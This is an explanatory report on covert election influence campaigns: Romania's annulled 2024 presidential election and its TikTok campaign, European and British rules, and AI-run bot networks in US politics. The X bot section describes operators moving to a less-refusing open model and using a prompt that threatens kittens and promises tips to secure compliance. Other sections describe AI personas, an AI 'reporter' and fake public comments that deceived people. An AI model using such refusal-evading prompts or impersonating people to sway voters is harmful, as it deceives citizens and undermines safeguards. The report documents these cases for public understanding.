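Hungary's authorities could do little about covert campaigning. Romania's Constitutional Court, by contrast, annulled a presidential election in December 2024, two days before the runoff, after intelligence agencies described a hidden TikTok campaign for one candidate. Evidence published since then points more firmly to Romanian money than to Russia, which many people had assumed was behind the campaign. The rules the campaign seems most clearly to have broken apply to Romanians and foreigners alike.

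### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist running as an independent, came first on November 24 with 22.94 percent of the vote. Pollsters had put him below 1 percent at the start of the month and at 10.6 percent a few days before the election, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). He had told the electoral authority that he spent nothing on his campaign.

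On November 20, before the vote, the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of online material promoting Georgescu that lacked a legally required code identifying the campaign's financial agent. TikTok replied two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence service found that Romanians could still see such material on election day.

The court ordered a recount after two candidates complained, and confirmed the first-round result on December 2. On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes that the Supreme Council of National Defense had discussed the previous week. On December 6, the court reversed itself and unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

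Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election because of unlabeled campaign material, misuse of platforms' algorithms, undeclared funding, and non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, according to Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025). All of these grounds would also have applied to a purely Romanian campaign. The court did not accuse Russia. According to the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, the decision never explicitly mentions foreign influence, although the judges relied partly on foreign intelligence and referred to Romania's sovereignty.

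Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the right to free elections covers the choice of a legislature and Romania's president isn't part of the legislature. The authorities barred Georgescu from running in the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025.

### What the intelligence notes contained

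The intelligence service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were old accounts that had done almost nothing until November 11. Each account had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The service treated this as deliberate, but 25,000 ordinary supporters would also have had separate addresses.

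TikTok gave the authorities much smaller numbers. It found 1,183 accounts that used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. It judged that 76 of these existed only to promote Georgescu and linked most of the others to real people who posted voluntarily.

Many of the volunteers took instructions from a Telegram channel called Propagator on which videos to post, which hashtags and emoji to add, and how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) calls Telegram an unofficial command hub for the campaign. Supporters who post what they believe under their own names are campaigning, even when somebody coordinates them. The 76 single-purpose accounts, and others that posed as Romania's anti-terrorist brigade and seemed to endorse Georgescu, come much closer to an influence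 operation.

The intelligence service said the TikTok campaign had secured Georgescu's first-round victory. But the interior ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, according to its *Information Note*. The ministry said views surged to hundreds of millions after November 25, when Georgescu had already won the first round and people everywhere were looking him up.

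The evidence of Russian involvement was mostly indirect. TikTok had found a network affiliated with Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that targeted users in Romania and Moldova, but the intelligence service didn't connect it to Georgescu's promoters. The ministry noted that some of his supporters had previously spread pro-Russian messages. The declassified documents also alleged cyberattacks that were probably state-backed, but those attacks don't show who paid for the videos.

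Readers of the same documents drew opposite conclusions about Russian involvement. *Undermining democracy* (2024), by BROD, a Bulgarian-Romanian group that studies disinformation, found clear signs of a state actor and Russian-linked infrastructure in the documents. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". In May 2025, VSquare, an investigative outlet covering Central Europe, reported that nobody had yet proved the Russian role the intelligence service had alluded to.

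Later findings have not settled whether Russia ran the TikTok campaign. *TikTok* (Luca, 2025) cites an investigation by the news site HotNews, which found accounts from the election campaign spreading pro-Putin propaganda the following spring. Russians may have controlled these accounts all along, or the owners may have rented them to a new client or admired Putin themselves. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of a hybrid campaign around the election. That accusation deserves more weight than the notes' comparisons with earlier Russian methods, but no court has yet convicted anyone of running the TikTok campaign for Russia.

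### The influencers a governing party paid for

Part of the ministry's case involved about 130 TikTok accounts whose owners had described the ideal president without naming anyone, using the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate (roughly "balance and integrity"). Other accounts, many apparently fake, then named Georgescu in the comments. The influencers found the job on an online marketplace that paid about 400 lei (some 80 euros) per 20,000 followers, and most did not know they were helping a particular candidate. The ministry called the campaign "identical" to one Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion.

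Two weeks after the annulment, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party then in government, had paid for this campaign. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) relays Snoop's account that Kensington Communication, an agency working for the party, chose the 130 influencers and supplied a script, and that the campaign drew 2.4 million views. Snoop's source at the tax authority was shocked that a party had used public money this way.

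Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and said it would file a criminal complaint. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, Kensington said it had chosen a different hashtag and somebody changed it on the FameUp marketplace. Nearly two years later, Buciu (2026) reported on the prosecutors' files in *Stenograme*, under a headline stating that someone had hijacked a campaign for Nicolae Ciucă, the Liberals' candidate, and adapted it for Georgescu. If so, the Liberals covertly paid for a campaign that ended up helping a rival.

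Snoop's claim that the tax authority had traced the payments to the party rests on a confidential source. According to Romania Insider's *Romanian tax authorities investigating far-right politician Călin Georgescu* (2024), the authority had publicly confirmed only that some influencers received money to spread messages supporting Georgescu. Invoices also don't show who typed Georgescu's name under the videos. It could have been a volunteer, a rival party's staff or a Russian operator.

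Cenusa (2024), in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, therefore went too far in writing that the tax investigation had "exonerated the Kremlin". The finding removed one piece of evidence against Russia, the supposed resemblance between this campaign and the one in Ukraine, but had no bearing on the cyberattacks or the accounts linked to Sputnik.

### The man who gave presents

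The prosecutors' most developed case is against Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who had worked as a programmer for cryptocurrency companies and used the TikTok name "bogpr". TikTok viewers can send livestream creators virtual gifts worth real money. Prosecutors charged Peșchir on October 9, 2026 with 874 acts of bribing voters, according to *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* (Pușcaș, 2026). They counted 868 gifts to 105 users, worth $251,065, and six cryptocurrency transfers to two people, worth $39,160.

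Prosecutors allege that Peșchir paid influencers to promote Georgescu during long livestreams and disguised the payments as rewards for creative work. He also gave presents to voters who declared their support, and users came to believe that a vote for Georgescu would earn them one.

The intelligence service wrote in 2024 that Peșchir had donated more than one million euros on TikTok. TikTok confirmed $381,000 in payments to accounts promoting Georgescu in the month before the vote, and the indictment covers $290,225. All three figures may be correct. Prosecutors had to show that each gift was meant to buy votes, and the largest figure may include gifts made for other purposes.

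Messages in the case file connect Peșchir to the campaign itself. Capital's *Stenograme din dosarul lui BogPR* reports that he contacted Georgescu's team on November 13, offering "a few ideas and a lot of money", and that Georgescu heard about him the next day. The administrator of the candidate's official account later advised Peșchir to delete their conversation. If the messages are authentic, the claim of a zero campaign budget is very hard to defend. Peșchir allegedly sent the earliest gifts a month before this contact, so the messages don't explain them.

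This case also had foreign leads, but they pointed to South Africa. The intelligence service noted that a South African company had offered Romanian influencers 1,000 euros for sharing a video, and that a co-owner of two of Peșchir's former employers had South African citizenship. It also thought his lifestyle cost more than his own company could pay for. None of this identifies a foreign client, and the bribery charge doesn't require one.

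Georgescu faces five cases, and prosecutors have sent two of them to trial, according to Stan's *Se strânge lațul în jurul lui Călin Georgescu* (2026). One concerns the alleged promotion of fascist ideas. In a separate fraud case, police had held him since September 29, 2026, when a court extended his detention to November 27. These charges don't establish who organized the TikTok campaign.

### How little of this involved AI

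The Constitutional Court cited artificial intelligence as one reason for annulling the election, but there is almost no public evidence of its use. The intelligence service's first note and the ministry's note both describe the TikTok campaign in detail without mentioning AI. The documented methods were paid influencers, coordinated volunteers, hashtags, fake commenters and gifts, all of which worked before AI could generate videos from prompts.

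The judges may have been thinking of TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning to choose what each viewer sees. Campaigners tried to exploit it, but every other candidate on TikTok relied on the same system. Romania's election was not overturned because of deepfakes, though operators used generative AI heavily in Hungary sixteen months later.

### What the foreign label changed

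Treating an operation of unclear origin as foreign made the public depend on evidence from intelligence agencies, which outsiders could not test. The Venice Commission warned that courts must not annul elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence, and said judges should state the violations and evidence precisely. Declassifying the intelligence notes helped, but they contained few documents or account names that independent researchers could check.

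The label also led officials to misread a domestic campaign. They took its scripted influencers, anonymous client and payment platform as signs of a Russian method. But these are also common in influencer marketing, and a Bucharest agency can use them as easily as Moscow can.

When the Liberal Party's role became public, people who had doubted the claims of Russian interference could dismiss the other allegations too, although the evidence of undeclared money was no weaker than before. Georgescu accused the Liberals of election manipulation and called on the prosecutor general to act. Cenusa expected the revelation to strengthen the far right.

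Domestic operators had little reason to stop. Candidates in the 2025 election copied Georgescu's TikTok method heavily, according to Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over*. CheckFirst's *Ads, Influence, and Democracy* (2024) describes a coordinated network of Facebook pages and websites that mainly backed another candidate, George Simion, and his far-right party. Similar ad campaigns had run for years before the election.

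A campaign-finance approach would have avoided much of this. The electoral bureau didn't have to show Russian involvement to issue its November 20 order, because the posts lacked a code that every campaign had to display. The order failed because TikTok apparently didn't carry it out fully. If the authorities had pursued undeclared spending as urgently as the foreign threat, voters might have learned about Peșchir's gifts before the first round.

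If a foreign state did interfere, a fine for missing labels would be a weak response. The Venice Commission also accepted that courts may consider state sovereignty when they weigh uncertain effects. But the authorities could have enforced the campaign finance rules first and kept investigating who was behind the money.

### European tools for foreign actors

The European Union uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for deceptive influence activity by foreign states and their proxies. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), does most of the monitoring. It recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025, involving 10,500 social media channels and websites. It judged that Russia had targeted elections in six countries that year, including Romania's rerun, and that the use of AI-generated text, audio and video had become routine.

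The EEAS attributed 29 percent of the incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China. It counts the other 65 percent as foreign manipulation without attributing them to either state. It explains that both countries avoid attribution by using covert networks aligned with their aims. That is surely true of some of these incidents, but alignment is weak evidence of foreign involvement where local politicians hold the same views, as in Hungary.

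The research that informs this policy is often limited in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) examines only Chinese and Russian uses of AI against foreign countries. That scope is reasonable for a center set up to counter threats from hostile states, but a policymaker who read only such work would not learn about Comm&Sense or the Pest pages.

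The strongest tool against foreign operations is sanctions. In October 2024, the EU created a sanctions list for people who carry out or support Russia's destabilizing activities, including information manipulation. People on the list lose access to their assets in the EU and may not travel there. The EU cannot use the list against a marketing firm that deceives its own country's voters for a local party unless someone shows a link to Russia.

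### European rules that apply to anyone

Three EU laws regulate what an operator or a platform does, with one exception for foreign sponsors. British law divides the matter differently.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Does nationality matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections | August 2023 for the first platforms | No |
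| EU political advertising regulation, Articles 11 and 12 | Political ads must carry a label and name their sponsor | October 10, 2025 | Only in the three months before a vote |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | August 2, 2026 | No |
| UK National Security Act 2023, section 13 | Bans interference linked to a foreign power | December 20, 2023 | Yes |
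| UK Elections Act 2022, digital imprints | Certain online campaign material must name its promoter | November 1, 2023 | No |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to consider how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" of their services contributes to election risks. This covers a fake network run from Bucharest as much as one run from Moscow. The European Commission can fine a platform that neglects these duties up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the law doesn't punish the network's operators.

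On December 17, 2024, the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election. It is examining TikTok's recommendation system and its policies on political ads and paid political content. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and in May 2025 the Commission said it was still investigating. In its defense, TikTok says it doesn't accept paid political ads. But the influencers were paid through an outside marketplace and Peșchir's money arrived as gifts, so neither would have appeared in TikTok's ad library.

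The Commission has enforced some of the DSA's transparency rules. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros, partly because users could buy the blue check mark that had once signaled a verified identity. The same day, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its ad library. These decisions may help researchers detect covert campaigns, whoever runs them. *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), by the election observer network EPDE, explains that TikTok had offered much less information than Meta and Google, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much of the activity was legal.

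Platforms also report on manipulation under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) counts one network removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior that targeted the European Economic Area in the second half of 2025. The duty to report applies to domestic and foreign networks alike, but this count has the same limits as those in Meta's threat reports.

The political advertising regulation comes closest to addressing the Romanian problem. It covers paid messages meant to influence a vote, so a party that hires influencers to describe the ideal president would probably have to ensure that viewers could see who was paying. The labeling rules took effect eleven months after the 2024 election. They don't cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, so they don't apply to unpaid volunteers. Article 5 also bars most non-EU sponsors in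 the three months before an election. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

Article 50(4) of the AI Act would have added little in Romania because the known campaign used little or no AI. It would also be a poor fit for High Five's short comments. Its disclosure duty for AI text covers only text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes responsibility for. The article applies most clearly to a deepfake published by a party or a marketing firm. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, but enforcement requires identifying the publisher.

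The media-monitoring company Sensika (2025) recommends stronger DSA enforcement before elections and real-time detection of algorithmic manipulation under the European Democracy Shield, a Commission plan against interference. Manipulation is a better basis for detection than nationality, because a platform can observe it long before anyone knows who paid for it.

### Why nationality matters more in the United Kingdom

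Section 13 of the National Security Act applies to people who act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. They commit an offense if, for example, they misrepresent their identity to manipulate how people vote, and they face up to 14 years in prison. The Online Safety Act treats this as a priority offense, so since March 2025 platforms have had to take proportionate measures to keep such content away from users. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine platforms that fail to comply up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

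No equivalent offense exists for covert domestic campaigning. If a British consultancy ran the same fake accounts for a British client, the platform would not have the same duty unless the content was illegal for another reason. It could still remove the accounts under its own rules.

The imprint law fills part of this gap. It applies to paid political ads by anyone, and to unpaid material from parties, candidates and certain registered campaigners. A British version of the Liberals' influencer campaign might well break it. But a private group that runs fake accounts without buying ads could fall outside it. Breaking the law also does not trigger the duties that come with a priority offense.

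The British approach is also hard for platforms to apply, because a company needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offense, including the link to a foreign power, before it treats a post as foreign interference. Romanian intelligence agencies had far greater powers and still struggled to show such a link. Out of caution, a platform might wait for proof that never arrives, or it might treat any post that sounds Russian as suspect.

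### Should the foreign tools cover citizens?

Extending FIMI monitoring, sanctions or the British offense to domestic operators would be one way to close the gap. The objection is that these tools are harsh because a foreign government has no right to take part in another country's election, whereas citizens have a right to take part in their own. Citizens may campaign together and exaggerate, often under a pseudonym. A government with such powers over its own citizens could use them against the opposition. The objection is even stronger under American constitutional law.

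Using sanctions against domestic influence operations would be dangerous because governments impose them without a trial. In May 2025, the EU put two German bloggers, Alina Lipp and Thomas Röper, on its Russia sanctions list for spreading propaganda. The Council of the EU cited their support for Russian policy, and they can challenge the decision in court. If a Russian connection were not required, governments could use the same power against almost any persistent critic.

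Most of the 1,183 accounts that TikTok examined in the Romanian case seem to have belonged to real supporters. A broad offense of domestic interference might have made them suspects just for joining a Telegram channel and copying its hashtags. The Venice Commission pointed out that success online does not mean a candidate has broken any rule. It found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulling an election.

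Defenders of regulation reply that the law can target conduct instead. Officials can ask who paid for a video, whether a campaign declared the cost, or whether one person controls fifty accounts without judging whether the video is true. The Venice Commission supports applying ordinary campaign finance and transparency rules to online campaigns, and comparable obligations to outside groups that join in. Such rules would have covered the Liberals' influencers regardless of which candidate the comments favored.

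This reply is convincing for paid campaigns, but conduct and speech can be hard to separate. Prosecutors accuse Peșchir of steering voters "implicitly but unequivocally", so a court will have to interpret conversations as well as count payments. EPDE cautions that not everyone who writes about a candidate should become a "political actor" with labeling duties, although people given that status can keep posting if they label their ads. Disclosure can also endanger someone with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an activist whom the army has accused of helping rebels. Applying the rules only above a minimum payment would spare most such people, but it would also exempt unpaid operators.

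## The United States: fake supporters on X and AI in the 2026 midterms

Researchers who study covert campaigns in American politics usually have only the posts, whereas Romanian prosecutors had payment records and private messages. As a result, the researchers know far more about how these campaigns work than about who runs them. The best-documented AI network of this kind posed as conservatives on X in 2024, and the researchers who exposed it could not identify who ran it.

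### Replies from 686 invented conservatives

In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University counted at least 686 accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts. They found a first post from January 23, 2024, although their summary puts the network's start in March. Activity was low until June, then rose sharply around the time of that month's debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On several later days, the accounts posted more than 1,000 replies supporting Trump or attacking the Democratic ticket.

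Every post was a reply to another user. Replies appear beneath the original post, so an account with no real followers could still reach a politician's audience. The accounts averaged about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake, and did not respond when someone replied to them.

The personas had European-sounding first and last names, and a few had short biographies such as "Girl Mom :)". Their pictures included Trump, Christian symbols, soldiers and cartoon characters. Many of their replies were about baseball, hockey and other sports, probably to make the accounts look like ordinary fans. The political replies mostly gave opinions and rarely contained outright falsehoods. They were apparently meant to make a candidate's support look larger than it was.

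The network took sides in seven races. It backed Trump for president and attacked four Democratic senators: Tammy Baldwin, Sherrod Brown, Bob Casey and Jon Tester. In two Republican primaries, it published more than 1,200 posts backing Frank LaRose over Bernie Moreno in Ohio's Senate race and more than 2,800 backing Blake Masters over Abraham Hamadeh in an Arizona House race. Some accounts defended North Carolina's voter identification law or opposed a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics.

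### The mistakes that exposed it

The accounts sometimes posted text that the operators had clearly not meant to publish. On May 7, 2024, one account replied to Senator Brown by saying it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model that its developer, Eric Hartford, had adapted to refuse fewer requests. After that, some posts included Dolphin's name or notes about their instructions. One post included a note that it avoided mentioning Israel, as instructed.

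Other posts referred to saving kittens and a $2,000 tip. Linvill and Warren traced these to a prompt that Hartford had published on a blog. The prompt promises the model money for obeying and warns that a kitten will die each time it refuses.

OpenAI declined to comment on the network, so outsiders don't know whether it banned the operators or they left by choice. Either way, OpenAI could no longer see their work after the switch. The switch also made the campaign cheap to run. In 2020 the marketing firm Rally Forge paid teenagers to post messages for a conservative group, whereas anyone can download Dolphin for free.

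According to Collier's NBC News story, *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, the researchers linked other accounts to the network through metadata, the content of their replies and the targets they attacked together. Kai-Cheng Yang, a Northeastern University researcher who reviewed the findings for NBC, noticed that the accounts often made up hashtags. For example, only one other post on X, from 2018, had used "#VoteFrankLaRose". A more careful operator could have filtered out the error messages and the odd hashtags, so the networks that researchers know about may be the badly run ones.

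### Probably American

Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and too carefully designed to be one enthusiast's work. They also doubted that a foreign government ran it, because of its mix of candidates and issues. They wrote that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely", but Linvill told NBC that a domestic actor was most likely.

The choice of targets is good evidence that no foreign government ran the accounts. Russia, China and Iran each have well-known priorities, and it's hard to see why any of them would prefer LaRose to Moreno, who had Trump's endorsement. It is weaker evidence against a foreign contractor with an American client, who would have the same targets as a domestic operator. The targets would fit a firm with several paying clients, or one donor with many interests.

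X removed many of the accounts after Collier asked about them, but did not reply. Before that, Linvill and Warren had found no sign that X had suspended any account in the network. Hamadeh's campaign had noticed a wave of critical messages whenever the candidate posted, but did not know where to report it.

### A second network that lost its script

A second pro-Trump network appeared on X shortly before the 2024 election and kept going after it. *PromptPasta* (2025), by Alethea, a company that sells online threat detection, describes at least 400 accounts that together averaged about 390 posts a day. They praised officials such as the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., again only in replies. The wording varied slightly each time, which made the accounts harder for Alethea's software to connect than accounts that paste identical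 text.

In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not release a list of Jeffrey Epstein's clients, and many of Trump's supporters were furious. The network's posts were divided too. Within a single minute, one account urged a Trump supporter not to judge Attorney General Pam Bondi too harshly and told another that Bondi or the leaders of the FBI should resign, according to NBC News' *A MAGA bot network on X is divided over the Trump-Epstein backlash*. Alethea thought that the models were echoing conservatives online instead of following a fixed script. An operator who automates hundreds of accounts may therefore lose control of the positions they take.

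It is uncertain which AI model the operators used. One account posted an error message that Alethea reproduced word for word with Google's Gemini, which suggests that the operators used Gemini for at least some posts. Alethea also asked Gemini whether the message sounded like its own, but a model's answer to that question is poor evidence.

The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports a larger count by the Bot Blocker Project, a group that studies bots. The group found more than 1,360 accounts, about 80 percent of them created in September and October 2024. The Insider puts their output at 123,000 replies with 4.7 million views, or about 38 views per reply. X suspended at least 70 accounts during Alethea's investigation, about 5 percent of the Bot Blocker Project's count.

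Neither group identified the operator. The accounts posted mostly on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time, which might point to an American office. But they usually replied within 15 minutes of a post by a media outlet or influencer, so their hours may reflect when those sources were posting. Both networks favored LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, but that doesn't establish that they shared an operator or client.

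Bot Blocker concluded that the United States had become one of the first G7 countries to use bots domestically outside an election period. This wording suggests the government was responsible, but no published evidence supports this. Sincere admirers, a contractor or a political group could all have had reasons to praise the administration.

### Avatars that may have been after money

In early 2026, The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated Trump supporters, mostly attractive young people talking to the camera. In nearly identical videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court offered friendship to anyone who supported Trump. Some videos had more than 500,000 views. Comments showed that many viewers took the avatars for real people, and Trump reposted a video from at least one account, according to The Star's reprint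 of the investigation, *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026).

TikTok reviewed the accounts, found "zero indication of covert influence operations", called them spammers seeking engagement, and said it was removing them. Some details support TikTok's conclusion. The captions contained misspellings such as "presidont", and one avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos but sounded American the next day. The makers may have been foreigners who cared only about attracting viewers. The Republican National Committee denied involvement.

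Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar network on the left. This is some evidence of an imbalance, although the Times had focused on tracking pro-Trump posts. A co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs networks of synthetic influencers, said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all tried to hire it for political work and that it had refused them. Doublespeed benefits from appearing to be in demand, but if the account is accurate, the interest isn't confined to one party.

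### Two cases with a named operator

In two cases from 2025 and 2026, published evidence connects an AI campaign aimed at Americans to a particular American person or firm.

In the first case, opponents of clean-heating rules proposed by the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California sent the agency more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises AI-powered "grassroots advocacy". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reported that Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, a gas utility that opposed the rules. That connection doesn't establish who paid for the comments.

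The campaign would have been ordinary lobbying if real residents had agreed to send the messages that software drafted. But the district grew suspicious of the comments and contacted about 175 senders. Three of the five who answered said they had written nothing, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were false, and people whose names had been misused had more reason to answer. The district never definitively concluded that AI had written the comments. In *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI* (2026), the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supports the rules, asks prosecutors to find out who funded the campaign and whether it broke the law.

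The second case was a news site called The Wire by Acutus, which claimed to offer independent reporting and published 94 articles in less than four months. In April 2026, a "reporter" named Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, asking for a written interview. Johnston (2026) found in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software. The site's public code contained a button for generating a draft story and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A Harvard professor had already answered the site's questions, believing that a group of independent journalists ran it.

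Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, offers circumstantial evidence about who ran the Acutus site. Only four X posts linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, wrote one and shared another. The site also quoted Hynes as an expert and promoted causes that matched the firm's client list. Several of its articles favored Republican Senate candidates in the midterms.

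Leading the Future, a political spending group funded by AI executives and investors, then confirmed part of the story. Without naming the vendor, it said a vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Johnston went further in the headline, writing that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the group $25 million, but OpenAI says this was a personal donation and that it neither funds nor directs the group.

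Some better-known episodes don't belong in this count. Rahil Prakash, a recent graduate, admitted inventing election polls under the name Median Strategies, and Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass cited one of them before the hoax became public. But Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) does not report that he used AI. The person identified as running an AI account that attacked Zohran Mamdani during the New York mayoral race lived in Canada, according to The Editors' *Leading Online Voice Against Mamdani Is an AI Bot* (2025).

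At least four networks remain unattributed: the two on X, the TikTok avatars, and a small group of partisan accounts that posed as models, jewelry sellers and artists, which Clemson's Media Forensics Hub described before the 2024 election. The avatars may have been foreign.

### AI ads with a sponsor's name on them

Open campaigning with AI cost far more. Campaigns and political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to the count Deck cited. That implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so almost any serious spending would have produced a very large percentage increase. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90 percent of the ads. The $187 million covers both deepfakes of opponents and ads that only used AI in place of stock footage.

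These ads aren't influence operations, because their sponsors are known, whereas nobody could question whoever ran the fake conservatives on X.

The missing AI disclosures are a different problem, because a viewer who knows that the Republican Party paid for an ad may still believe that a Democrat really said the words in it. The Wesleyan Media Project found no AI disclosure in more than 70 percent of its 220 videos. The true share could be higher, because researchers are more likely to miss a realistic AI video if it has no label.

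The two problems need different remedies. Viewers can't tell from a sponsor's name that a scene never happened, and readers couldn't tell from an "AI-generated" label on a bot's reply who had paid for it. Ordinary sharing can also combine the problems. When Trump reposted the avatar video, followers could see that he had shared it but not who had made it.

### X announced a Chinese operation and not the American ones

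Rules against the covert campaigns were patchy. According to Collier, X's policies did not explicitly prohibit AI-run fake accounts in 2024, although X evidently found some grounds for removing them. OpenAI already prohibited using ChatGPT to mislead people. For the comments sent to the regulator, the main issue was whether someone had used residents' names without permission.

Outsiders exposed all of these campaigns. X may have quietly deleted other networks, but it published nothing about the two pro-Trump ones. It did announce that it had found a Chinese bot farm trying to turn Americans against AI data centers. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, found that they had no engagement, and said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers," according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

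Political sympathy could explain the difference, since X's owner, Elon Musk, supported Trump in 2024 and the second network praised Musk too. X may also have wanted to avoid the political risk of naming an American operator, or it may not have known who ran the American networks.

The published research has a similar gap. The 2026 reports listed by the Media Forensics Hub, where Linvill works, are about operations by Iran, China and Russia. Its researchers may still be looking at domestic ones, but X has made it much harder for researchers to get data, and familiar foreign groups are easier to recognize, as Spamouflage was in the Philippines.

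The government had little role. Collier reported that US intelligence agencies generally don't plan to counter disinformation that originates in the United States. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive legal institute, said that the 2024 network probably broke no law if Americans ran it. He added that if a political spending group had hired someone to run the bots, its financial disclosures would not necessarily show that. Impersonating a real politician, as robocalls imitating Biden's voice did in New Hampshire in 2024, raises separate legal questions.

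### Did any of it change minds?

None of the researchers who exposed these networks measured their effect on votes. By mid-September 2024 the Clemson network had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one repost or like for every 23 posts. A typical post got several dozen views, so the network probably got several million views in total. Both candidates it backed in Republican primaries lost. Linvill told Axios in *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

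AI can be persuasive in conversation. In an experiment published in *Nature*, 2,306 Americans talked in 2024 to a chatbot that argued for either Trump or Kamala Harris. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of traditional video ads in 2016 and 2020, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas the accounts on X left a sentence or two and never replied again, so the experiment is a better guide to what a future network could do if its accounts argued back than to what these accounts did.

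Bots may also influence what candidates talk about online. A study of Ohio's 2022 elections concluded that they did, according to WYSU's *How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (2026). It's hard to be sure, because candidates and bots often react to the same news.

The campaign against the air rules is the most likely to have had a practical effect, because it only had to influence a few officials. The district scrapped its plan after receiving the comments. But SoCalGas and its allies had also lobbied openly, encouraging mayors and other officials to write letters and testify, and the rules might have failed even without the false comments.

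## Detecting coordination without knowing who is behind it

X removed many of the accounts that posed as conservatives in 2024, even though nobody had worked out who ran them. A platform can do this because its rules forbid the deception no matter who is responsible. Domestic operators have an advantage when investigators look for signs of foreign origin, but much less of one when investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike.

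### Clues that point abroad

The usual clues are mismatches between where an account claims to be and where its operator seems to be. A foreign operator typically connects through a proxy, a computer elsewhere that hides the operator's real location. The Russians behind the fake institute had to hide their location even to open ChatGPT. An American posing as a different American can connect from home without revealing a foreign location.

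Proxies can mislead investigators too. Maldita.es' *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026) describes 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-made videos of protests in 18 countries. Some operators told the Spanish fact-checking foundation that they hid their location to qualify for TikTok's payments to creators, which are available in only a few countries. They seemed to be after money, and some had posted fakes about every candidate in the same election. Some also sold accounts once they had an audience, so investigators may learn nothing about an account's current owner from its history.

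Payment currency is another clue. Meta found that the network in France and Spain had paid for its ads mostly in US dollars, an odd choice for pages posing as local media in France and West Africa. The Pakistani military's network paid mostly in rupees, as a local advertiser would.

Domestic operators rarely make telltale language errors such as "Svetofor coalition", and foreign operators can now ask a language model to remove them.

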